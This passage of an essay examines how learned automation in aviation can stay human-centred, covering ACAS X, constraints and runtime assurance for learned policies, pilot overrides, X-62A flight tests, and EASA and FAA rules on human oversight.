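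Other monitors can take over part of the crew's job of watching the automation. Runtime assurance can block commands that would break a fixed safety limit. People on the ground can look for patterns across many flights. For example, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to maneuver, and researchers and regulators use these reports to find problems. This can reveal faults that no single crew would notice, but usually only after the event.

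**Predictability** means different things for engineers and pilots. Engineers can repeat a test on a frozen model and get the same result, but a pilot may still be unable to foresee its behavior. Training can teach pilots its limits and main exceptions, as EUROCONTROL recommended. Designers can also penalize confusing behavior during optimization, as the ACAS X team did with reversals.

A model that keeps learning fails this principle because both the pilots' expectations and the engineers' test results go out of date. If each aircraft learned separately, crews would also meet different behavior in aircraft of the same type. Sarter and Woods found that three slightly different versions of one flight computer's software caused many rejected entries. A better approach is to collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground, and release a tested version to the whole fleet. ACAS X suits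 this approach because an update requires only a new table.

A language model is more predictable if it can only find and quote passages from an approved manual. Billings suggested a similar library role for early artificial intelligence, but that role can be critical to safety. At Nagoya, the crew poorly understood how to override the autopilot, partly because the manual explained it unclearly. An assistant that quoted the wrong passage in such an emergency could do serious harm.

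TCAS lacks **knowledge of intent**, a weakness that optimization reduces but does not remove. An aircraft that is about to level off safely below another can look the same as one that will keep climbing into its path. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data came during normal operations. In these cases, ACAS X often advises pilots to level off, which they usually already planned to do, so the advice works as a statistical substitute for knowing their plan.

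The systems on two aircraft exchange some information about intent. One sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other selects compatible advice. Pilots could tell a language model their plans in ordinary words, which is an advantage over most cockpit automation, but they would still need to check that it had interpreted those plans correctly.

### Are the principles obsolete, or more necessary?

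One could argue that learning makes the principles obsolete. The principles require automation that people can follow, while optimization can find better answers because it isn't limited to rules people would think of. The delay in ACAS X, for example, avoids unnecessary alerts and bad advice that the system would later have to reverse. If a system is safer across billions of simulated flight hours, simplifying it for the pilot's benefit could lead to deaths.

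Billings also argued for human command on the grounds that people could learn from experience and respond to new situations, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. Learned systems have reduced that difference, which weakens his argument.

Others think the old lessons matter more than ever. Gawron wants developers of autonomous aviation systems to apply them "lest we repeat the mistakes of the past". *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* argues that AI tools create new demands for coordination, which designers should consider as early as possible. Woods and Sarter's three conditions for automation surprises also support this view, because a learned system may meet all three. It may act without an immediate instruction, be hard for pilots to understand, and give them little useful feedback about its reasons.

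The history of ACAS X mostly supports the second position. Its first version was already safer than TCAS in simulation, but the developers found it unacceptable because it repeatedly reversed its advice. The simulations assumed a standard response to the advice, while a real crew might stop trusting a system after repeated reversals. The developers found the problem because they measured what pilots would experience as well as the number of near collisions.

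But the delay shows that predictability should not require pilots to be able to derive every decision, as long as they can learn what the system will do and how to respond. ACAS X makes this fairly easy because it has one narrow job and a short list of possible instructions. A learned system that planned a whole descent or diversion would make too many choices for pilots to learn them all as exceptions, so it would have to show its plan early enough for them to question it.

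## How can a pilot direct a learned system?

Pilots can direct an ordinary autopilot by setting targets such as a heading or an altitude because engineers wrote its rules to use those targets. A learned controller follows a policy, a function that maps each situation to an action, and training may not give that policy any settings a pilot can adjust. Designers who want a directable system, one that people can redirect smoothly, have to add controls for this. A pilot might use them to restrict the policy's actions, set its goal, or override it.

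### One conflict and two ways out

Suppose a learned system has to keep an airliner clear of another aircraft. It gives each possible maneuver a score,

score = fuel + *w* × discomfort,

and chooses the lowest. The weight *w* sets how much a smooth ride counts against fuel. To use invented numbers, climbing costs 4 units of fuel and 3 of discomfort, and turning right costs 8 and 1. At *w* = 1 the climb scores 7 and the turn 9, so the system climbs. At *w* = 2 both score 10, and above that the system turns.

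Now suppose the pilot has heard reports of turbulence above and forbids climbing. With *w* still at 1, the system turns, and the score worsens from 7 to 9. The display should show this 2-point increase before the pilot confirms the ban.

The pilot could also get the turn by raising *w* to 3, which gives the turn a score of 11 and the climb a score of 13. But if the next conflict needs a longer turn that uses 12 units of fuel, the turn will score 15 and the system will climb into the turbulence. A weight only sets how much discomfort counts relative to fuel, so a pilot who wants to rule out the climb needs a constraint.

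### Constraints

The simplest constraint is a mask, which removes forbidden actions from the policy's choices. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, the masked policy is

π′(*a* | *s*) = *m*(*a*) π(*a* | *s*) / Σ *m*(*b*) π(*b* | *s*),

where *m* is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum covers all actions *b*. A policy that would climb with probability 0.7, turn with 0.2 and descend with 0.1 will, once the pilot forbids climbing, turn two times in three and descend otherwise. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses a mask to keep a learned truck driver from unsafe actions, and also gives the policy preference weights.

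If only one action remains, the formula gives it a probability of 1, however bad it is. Suppose the pilot has banned a climb, other traffic blocks the turn, and a descent would bring the aircraft too close to a third aircraft. The system will descend. If the designers have also masked every action that breaks separation, no action remains and the formula divides by zero. A programmer has to decide what happens then, and the easy fix is to drop the pilot's ban and climb. The system should instead report that no permitted maneuver keeps the aircraft separated, and offer the climb for the pilot to approve. If there is no time for an answer, it needs to follow a fixed order of priorities that pilots have learned beforehand.

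A mask can also make the scores wrong. As in ACAS X, an action's score usually includes the results of the best choices available afterward. The turn's 8 units of fuel might include the savings from climbing to a more efficient altitude ten minutes later. If the ban still applies then, the turn might use 11 units, and the ban would add 5 units instead of 2. The system would have to recalculate the whole plan under the ban, or designers would have to train the policy with bans of this kind.

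**Constrained optimization** puts the limit into the training. Engineers look for the policy π with the lowest expected cost *J*(π) whose expected violations *G*(π) stay within a limit *d*. A common method is to minimize

*J*(π) + μ(*G*(π) − *d*),

raising the multiplier μ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy complies. But if μ falls to zero, nothing in the training discourages violations any more. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prevent this by setting a minimum for μ. They address constraints on the state in which a system ends up, which for an airliner might be landing with a required fuel reserve. They proved that a high enough minimum makes the penalty exact, meaning that the best policy under the penalty also satisfies the constraint. Averaged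 over ten runs, their method produced more solutions within the permitted band than a comparison method that handled the constraint in the same way.

That is progress, but because the limit applies to average violations, a policy can satisfy it and still break the rule badly on a few flights. Pilots also cannot add a new constraint in the air unless the designers made it one of the policy's inputs.

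**Runtime assurance** acts during the flight. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a monitor that switches from an unverified autopilot to a verified recovery controller when it detects danger. Auto GCAS does much the same for a human pilot. Recovery controllers are safe but likely to disrupt whatever the aircraft was doing, so the monitor should not switch too readily. Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to determine when it should switch. This may reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it puts a learned component into the layer that is supposed to be simple enough to verify.

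### Runtime assurance in flight

An abrupt switch is not the only option. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the pilot's commands with those of a backup maneuver. They tested their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research on autonomous flight. It repeats four steps:

1. Predict the aircraft's path if it began the backup maneuver now. In most of these tests the maneuver was a level turn through 180 degrees.
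2. Find *h*, the smallest margin to any limit along that path.
3. Calculate λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>, where β is a constant. Far from any limit λ is close to 0, and at the limit it is 1.
4. Send the aircraft (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command.

For example, if β is 0.002 per foot and the smallest margin is 350 feet, λ is about 0.5. If the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.4 *g* and the backup maneuver calls for 1.2 *g*, the aircraft receives a command of 0.8 *g*. The pilot's command has less weight as the aircraft nears the limit.

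Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails passed all 14 test points. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. But the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a *g*, because Guardrails limited the command and the aircraft overshot it slightly.

In Guardrails, λ falls as the aircraft moves away from the limit, so the pilot regains full control after an intervention without pressing anything. But the designers also wanted to spare pilots abrupt changes, and a smooth intervention is easier to miss. At Nagoya, the first officer did not realize how strongly the autopilot was opposing him. A display of λ would show pilots how much of their command was reaching the aircraft.

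The protection had other drawbacks. While the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The designers could have reduced this by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. Guardrails also started to intervene well above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly because nothing limited its pitch or angle of attack. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, so whether it holds for a real aircraft depends on how well the model fits that aircraft.

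Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise both human pilots and AI, but a human was flying in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A. The network only had to hold steady, level flight, so it was much easier to supervise than one that maneuvers aggressively.

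### Giving the policy a goal or a preference

Constraints specify what a policy should avoid. A pilot can also give it a goal to achieve, such as a waypoint and an arrival time. The designers make the goal *g* an input, so the policy becomes π(*a* | *s*, *g*), and train it on many different goals. They can also make the preference weights *w* an input. For each practice run, they pick new weights at random and use them to score the result. A single policy then learns a range of trade-offs, and a pilot can change *w* in flight.

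Engineers can also train a separate policy for each weighting, as *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did for small aircraft flying over cities. Its experiments traded off noise, energy use and vertical separation two at a time. Each policy trained for 10,000 iterations and then flew 100 test episodes. A fixed set of policies is easier to test than a continuous dial, but the pilot can choose only from that set. Some experiments gave vertical separation no weight, which is useful for research but should not be an option on any cockpit control.

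A policy may not respond properly to the weights it is given. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three computer games by giving trained agents 30 sets of weights and checking whether more weight on an objective raised the result on that objective. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the results always rise with the weight and −1 if they always fall.

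In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87, so the weights worked fairly well. In Snake, one objective reached 0.96, but another was −0.66, meaning that raising its weight tended to produce less of it. In a battle game, one of the weights had almost no effect on the agent (0.06). The usual performance measures did not reveal these failures, and on some of those measures, agents that never received any weights scored best.

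A comfort dial with the same fault might do nothing, or make the ride rougher, even on a system that performed well overall. Results from games cannot show how common this would be in aircraft, but they are evidence that engineers have to test the dial separately from overall performance. Engineers could replay the same traffic while raising *w* in steps and check that discomfort falls.

Even a policy that responds perfectly to *w* can miss a good option. Suppose the aircraft in the example could also slow down, using 6.5 units of fuel and causing 2 of discomfort. A pilot might well want this compromise, but no value of *w* selects it, because slowing down beats the turn only when *w* is below 1.5 and the climb only when *w* is above 2.5. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, weighted sums cannot reach some reasonable compromises and cannot enforce a strict order of priority. A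 short list of maneuvers, with the fuel and discomfort of each, would let the pilot choose to slow down.

### Speech and guesses about intent

Pilots could also say what they want aloud, for example "keep it smooth and don't climb". Software would have to turn this into a value of *w* and a mask, but the request doesn't include a number for "smooth" or a time limit for "don't climb". Pilots and controllers already catch misunderstandings by reading instructions back. A learned system could do the same by displaying "No climb for 20 minutes. Turning right, 4 more units of fuel" before it acts.

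A system might instead infer what a pilot wants from past choices. If the pilot in the example rejects the climb and turns instead, the scores imply that *w* is above 2. But this pilot was avoiding turbulence and may care no more about comfort than before. If so, a system that set *w* above 2 would keep choosing turns in smooth air and wasting fuel.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment, conducted with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, on whether people respond better to advice that matches their own habits. Sixteen Irish air traffic controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. Later they handled the same conflicts, disguised by rotating the map and renaming its points, with advice that supposedly came from automation. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution.

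Controllers accepted 75.0 percent of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6 percent of the rest. They also responded faster to advice based on their own solutions, taking an average of 4.9 seconds rather than 5.9. The effect is substantial, and fairly convincing because their solutions were disguised. Controllers still rejected a quarter of their own solutions, either because they distrusted the supposed automation or because they did not always solve the same problem in the same way.

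Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions and 12 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions across both kinds, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether a system has correctly inferred someone's intent.

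Both studies based their advice on controllers' recorded solutions, not on a working learned system. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues built such a system and tried it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts. These were too few to train a personal model, so the researchers constructed the personal models themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. They compared these with a model trained on the whole group and with one that optimized separation and flight path and ignored controllers' habits.

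In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimized advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. The researchers concluded that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but their data only partly support this. Explaining the advice in more detail did not increase acceptance. The researchers suggest that the explanations made it easier for controllers to see when the system was aiming for a different separation distance from the one they preferred, which would be a useful effect even without greater acceptance.

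Controllers generally responded better to the optimized advice when its separation distance was close to the one they preferred, so the researchers proposed making that distance adjustable. For a cockpit, an explicit setting like this seems better than having the system guess the pilot's style, since it needs no training data and the other pilot can read it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn had warned that personalized automation could make handovers between controllers harder, because each has to understand what the other is doing. Two pilots sharing one aircraft would have the same problem.

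### What should happen after an override?

An override replaces or cancels what the automation is doing, but pilots can mean different things by it. Designers have to decide in each case who has control afterward and what the policy does next. One reasonable set of rules would be:

| Pilot's action | Control afterward | What the policy does next |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a maneuver, for example by turning 10 degrees further | Policy | Keeps the new heading as its target until the conflict is over |
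| Forbids a maneuver | Policy | Replans without it until the pilot lifts the ban |
| Takes over one task, such as steering | Pilot steers, policy does the rest | Plans around the pilot's steering |
| Disconnects the policy | Pilot | Stops all commands and does not restart by itself |

MCAS broke the last of these rules by reactivating five seconds after pilots had trimmed against it. Its engineers could fix this by rewriting a rule in its software. An unwanted response from a learned policy may instead come from its training.

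Suppose a pilot steers 2 miles to the right of the planned track to avoid a storm, then lets go of the controls. In training, the policy earned its best scores by returning to the track after gusts of wind. Its inputs show an aircraft 2 miles off track, which a strong wind could also have caused, so it steers back toward the storm. If it closes the gap at a rate proportional to the distance, the aircraft's distance from the track after *t* minutes is

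*x*(*t*) = 2*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>.

With *k* = 0.5 per minute, the aircraft is only about 0.7 miles from its old track after two minutes, because the policy corrects for the pilot's decision as if it were a disturbance.

The remedy is for the override to change the target, so that the policy holds the aircraft 2 miles to the right. In a conventional autopilot, engineers can find the target and change it. A learned policy must take the target as an input and be trained on targets that change partway through a flight. Even then, it may respond late. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game, the agent adapted after a short delay, which they attributed to its network's memory of earlier steps. A pilot might mistake such a delay for a failed override and push harder.

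An override can also put the aircraft in a situation that was rare in training. A policy is trained mostly on the situations its own actions lead to. If it nearly always climbs out of conflicts, it may have little training in tight turns at low speed. If such turns made up one in 100,000 training steps, the policy's average score could be excellent even with useless actions in those turns. A pilot who made such a turn by hand and then gave control back would be relying on the policy in a situation it had rarely been trained on.

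Engineers can add random overrides to training, though simulated pilots may not intervene the way real ones do. Engineers can also let the policy take back control only in conditions they have tested, and have it warn the pilots otherwise. This limit is safer, but it leaves the pilots flying by hand in an unusual situation, when they might most want help.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A. According to DefenseScoop (2024), they made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, which the Air Force called the first use of machine learning to control a fighter's flight path. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines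 of flight-critical software during the program.

Two safety pilots were aboard throughout, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never needed to take over. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if each flight had a 13 percent chance of needing a takeover, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 21. The flights also did not all test the same agent, because engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Since nobody took over, the flights provide no evidence about how an agent behaves after an override.

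The team could make changes this quickly because it did not have to trust each new agent. An official quoted by AFRL credited the aircraft's safety trip system, which let the team fly an updated agent within hours without airworthiness problems. Runtime assurance is attractive for learned automation mainly because engineers can verify the protection once and keep changing the agent.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, describes a team that trained a new type of neural network and flew it on the X-62A within six months. The task, inputs and actions were fixed, and the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors. By August 2026 it was using them, and D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights.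 Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, says the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by its users, which combines a learned policy with human constraints.

The technology is also moving beyond a single research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human "on the loop". A person in that role usually supervises and can step in, which Billings would have called management by exception.

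### How much time is there to intervene?

Management by exception works only if the person has time to object. *Flying* magazine gives the speed in the X-62A's dogfights as 1,200 miles per hour. If that was how fast the two aircraft were closing, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. The controllers in Westin's first experiment took 6.9 seconds on average to reject a piece of advice, though they only had to read it and press a button. At that closing speed and range, no safety pilot could reliably have corrected a bad decision.

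Airliners usually have more time. Two of them meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover about 1.7 nautical miles in 6.9 seconds, and a system that predicts conflicts several minutes ahead can propose a maneuver while they are still tens of miles apart. The pilot then has time to override it, provided the system shows its plan as soon as it has one. In the last few seconds, only limits set in advance and enforced by runtime assurance can help.

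Pilots would therefore have to give some directions before knowing exactly what would happen. A ban on climbing that made sense near a storm could rule out the best escape from a conflict an hour later. Every standing constraint should expire at a set time or place, and the display should show it until it does.

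## What do regulators require of AI that shares control?

By September 2026, EASA had guidance and a proposed rule for learned automation but no final rule, and the FAA had published principles. General rules such as 25.1302 still apply, and regulators can set extra conditions for a particular project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already using its first AI guidance to set such conditions.

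### Who decides, who can override, and who is there

EASA gave its fullest guidance on shared control in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper sorts AI into levels by how much authority is kept by the end user, such as a pilot or controller. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Who is present |
|---|---|---|---|
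| **1A: augmentation** | User, with better information | User makes every decision | User |
| **1B: assistance** | User, helped by the system's suggestions | User makes every decision | User |
| **2A: cooperation** | User, or system under the user's direction | User, for every decision and action | User |
| **2B: collaboration** | Both, with the system making some decisions fairly independently | User, for every action | User |
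| **3A: safeguarded automation** | System | User, for selected decisions, after an alert | User, monitoring remotely |
| **3B: unsupervised automation** | System | Nobody | Nobody |

At level 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. At level 2B, the person and the system can change it as they go. EASA's example of 2B is a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the pilot. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from EUROCONTROL, identifies the step from 2A to 2B as the sharpest break with today's cockpits.

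EASA describes the user at Level 2A as having full authority, but one of its examples is a system that decides to continue an automatic landing while the pilot remains free to abandon it. "Full authority" here means that the pilot can always step in, even though the system makes the decision. Billings would have called this management by exception, and he preferred management by consent.

EASA illustrates 2B with a descent in which the system controls speed and the pilot controls attitude and trim without touching the throttles. Giving each task to one party at a time would prevent the pilot and the system from working against each other on the same lever, as they did on Scandinavian 751. Separate tasks can still conflict, as they did at Nagoya. In EASA's descent, if the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows and the system adds thrust. If the engines are mounted below the wings, the extra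 thrust pushes the nose up further.

### What EASA kept, added and left out

Issue 02 has chapters on explanations for users, human-AI teaming, styles of interaction, errors, and failures. These chapters and the definitions of the levels cover most of Billings's list.

| Principle | EASA's guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Command | User can intervene at Levels 1 and 2 and stays accountable | Kept, but with only partial authority at 2B |
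| Information, observability | Explanations are understandable, reliable, relevant and well timed | Kept and made more specific |
| Monitoring the automation | Failure management, data recording and safety checks in service | Kept and extended |
| Error resistance and tolerance | Error management | Kept |
| Predictability | Explanations help users anticipate behavior, and the model is frozen at approval | Partly kept |
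| Knowledge of intent | Shared awareness of the situation at 2B, but not necessarily at 2A | Partly kept |
| Directability | Override at 2A and 2B, with tasks reassigned during flight only at 2B | Partly kept |
| Involvement | Users take part in design and testing, but the levels set no minimum role in flight | Mostly missing |

The main addition is learning assurance, which is evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. EASA also wants a precise description of the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it may operate. EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* also asks applicants to ensure that Level 2 systems do not create attachment or manipulate the user's behavior, which was not a concern with the autopilots Billings wrote about.

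The definitions of 2A and 2B let users intervene but set no minimum time for them to notice a problem, understand it and act. They also do not specify what a system should do after an override, so they would not rule out one that restarts by itself, as MCAS did.

The weaker treatment of intent at level 2A is also hard to justify. EASA requires feedback to the user at this level but does not consider communication essential. The Nagoya autopilot was much simpler than a virtual copilot, but the crew still needed to know that it was commanding a climb.

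The EUROCONTROL paper is more detailed, with 165 requirements in eight areas. It applies them to three prototypes: an assistant for a startled pilot flying alone, one that helps a crew choose another airport, and one that handles routine work in a remote control tower. The design teams found the requirements acceptable, which suggests that the requirements are usable but not that they improve pilots' or controllers' performance.

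### A camera that finds the runway

One use case in Issue 02 is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. According to AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024), the system uses a forward-facing camera to recognize and track a runway that the pilot has selected or the flight plan specifies, then gives landing guidance much like the radio beams of an instrument landing system. It is for hard-surface runways, in daylight and good visibility, on flights under the US rules for general aviation. EASA classifies it as Level 1A.

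Under EASA's objectives, the applicant would supply roughly the following evidence, with details added here for illustration:

1. **Users and task.** A list of who will use the system, what training they have, and what it helps them do.
2. **Concept of operations.** The permitted runways, light and weather, the division of work, and what happens if the camera loses the runway on final approach.
3. **Pilots' input.** Records showing that pilots took part in planning, design and testing.
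4. **Functional analysis.** A breakdown separating the learned part, which recognizes the runway, from the conventional software around it.
5. **Level.** Reasons for choosing 1A, such as that the system only informs a pilot who makes the decisions and flies.
6. **Safety assessment.** An analysis of what wrong guidance could do, including when the camera sees something outside the operational domain, such as a snow-covered runway.
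7. **Learning assurance.** Proof that the images represent the permitted conditions and that the model works on runways it was not trained on.
8. **Explanation and monitoring.** A display that tells the pilot when not to rely on the guidance, and a way to detect declining performance in service.

The seventh item could be the most expensive. To show with 95 percent confidence that dangerously wrong guidance occurs on fewer than one approach in 10,000, the applicant would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a single case. A camera taking 30 images a second collects a million images in a little over nine hours, but images from the same approach share a runway, the light and the weather, so they provide far less evidence than a million separate tests.

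Suppose a manufacturer connects the guidance to an automatic landing system. If the combined system decides whether to continue the landing, it resembles EASA's example of Level 2A. The manufacturer might argue for Level 1A, because the classification excludes tasks given to subsystems without machine learning, such as a conventional autopilot. EASA tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. That seems right here, because the pilot has to supervise the whole landing.

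The manufacturer would also face EASA's limit on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. EASA initially accepts it only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A daylight aid that a pilot can check by looking out of the window may qualify, but a learned function that lands an airliner in fog would not.

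Applicants also lacked an agreed method for producing the evidence. In March 2024, a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still writing an industry standard for machine learning, and EASA expected to fill gaps in its guidance as that work progressed. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI.

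### From guidance toward law

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on November 10, 2025, with its proposal NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal was open for comment for three months. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that took effect in stages from August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules will reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

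One of those requirements is human oversight, in Article 14. According to SAIG's guide to the article, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them, and organizations that use the systems must assign competent, trained people to oversee them. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, points out that two of the most useful features are required only "where appropriate": built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and information that helps people decide when to intervene.

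In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled process.

The proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work for a September 2026 conference and included the first proposal but not a second.

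### Operations with nobody present

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations where the user is remote or absent. The comment period ended on August 12, and EASA's consultation page lists only the proposed version.

Level 3B falls outside Billings's definition of human-centered automation, since he excluded fully autonomous aircraft. EASA still describes its framework as human-centric, apparently in the broader sense that the technology should serve and protect people. That aim is reasonable, but it does not put a person in command of the flight.

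Level 3A is closer to the boundary. Billings's principles covered aircraft flown by remote control, so distance alone does not exclude it. But EASA's example in Issue 02 is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. That operator can stop a flight but is hardly managing the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet has 20 drones, each drone sends an alert at a random time about once every ten hours, and each alert takes five minutes to handle. The chance that another alert will arrive before the operator has finished with the first is then about 15 percent, and it would be much higher if a storm affected several drones at once.

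*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In "remote oversight", a person steps in when alerted. In "delegated oversight", an independent system imitates a human overseer. Delegated oversight might work well as a safety device, as runtime assurance does, but it is harder to call it human oversight because Article 14 requires oversight by people. EASA could argue that people oversee the monitoring system, but they would then be supervising the flight through two automated systems.

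These operations may be far off for airliners. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects 3B approvals in 2050. Learned agents already fly fighters under human supervision, so the delay is probably due to the difficulty of proving that such systems are safe enough for passengers.

### The FAA's objection to teammates

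The FAA has the same concern about responsibility but rejects much of EASA's vocabulary. In its roadmap, the FAA tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, and says that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA argues that human-sounding language makes it less clear who is responsible and leads pilots to expect a machine to fail the way a person does.

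The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays as the designer left it, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and calls for different safety methods for each. Under the roadmap, regulators should treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI.

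The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant" and repeats the demand for behavior that is predictable and unambiguous to the pilot. It classifies automation task by task:

- **Assistive** automation helps with a task but cannot perform it.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no monitoring while it is working, but the pilot can also do the task and must do so in some conditions.
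- **Autonomous** automation needs no monitoring and gives the pilot no way to do the task, so it has to cope with every possible condition.

These categories are better than EASA's levels at exposing a designer who expects automation to work without the crew's attention but relies on the crew to stop it when it goes wrong, as Boeing did with MCAS. Under these categories, MCAS would have had to either let pilots recognize the fault, as supervised automation, or handle a faulty sensor by itself, as autonomous automation.

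EASA's levels are more informative about automation that negotiates with a pilot or reassigns tasks during a flight. If manufacturers build such systems, the FAA will need to evaluate how they share work with the pilot, even if it discourages the word "teaming".

### Does oversight come with the means?

Pilots' organizations want stricter limits than either regulator. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position of the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, argues that AI should offer a pilot options and "never a fixed outcome". The AI should show how it selected the options and how confident it is, and the pilot should start any action. ECA also told Halldale that rules should not appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, a position that would seem to exclude Level 2B.

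Offering options makes sense for a diversion, when the crew has time to compare them, and Layton and colleagues had suggested something similar. It would be a poor rule when a collision is seconds away. ACAS X gives only one instruction for that reason, and Auto GCAS has saved pilots who were unable to choose.

The pilots make a stronger case about accountability. They argue that people who answer for the result must have matching control, understanding and authority, and that unclear liability might push pilots toward decisions that protect them legally rather than the safest ones. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, raises a similar concern, asking what liability a controller will have when "compelled to obey the machine's orders".

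Other aviation professionals are also cautious. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports that respondents gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and that two-thirds rejected at least one. Respondents' concerns included accountability and loss of skills. Industry has been more welcoming. The training company CAE told Halldale that the proposal was meant to ensure that AI systems meet safety expectations by design.

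Article 14 requires a design that people can actually oversee. EASA wrote that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The charge that "human oversight" gives people responsibility without means is therefore unfair to the rules as written.

But the criticism is fair for Level 2B, where EASA gives the user only partial authority but holds them as accountable as they are in current practice. A pilot could therefore have to answer for a decision that the system made fairly independently. The pilot can override the system, but that helps only if they notice the problem in time. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often missed conflicts even when the automation waited for their consent.

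The FAA's roadmap offers a better principle, that responsibility moves to the designer when automation takes over work from people. But it is not law, and US operating rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

Regulators could bring the two closer by taking each failure that a manufacturer expects the user to catch and applying the kind of measurable test that would strengthen 25.1302. If too many ordinary pilots missed the failure or corrected it too late, the manufacturer could not count human oversight as a safeguard against it and would have to redesign the system to handle it.
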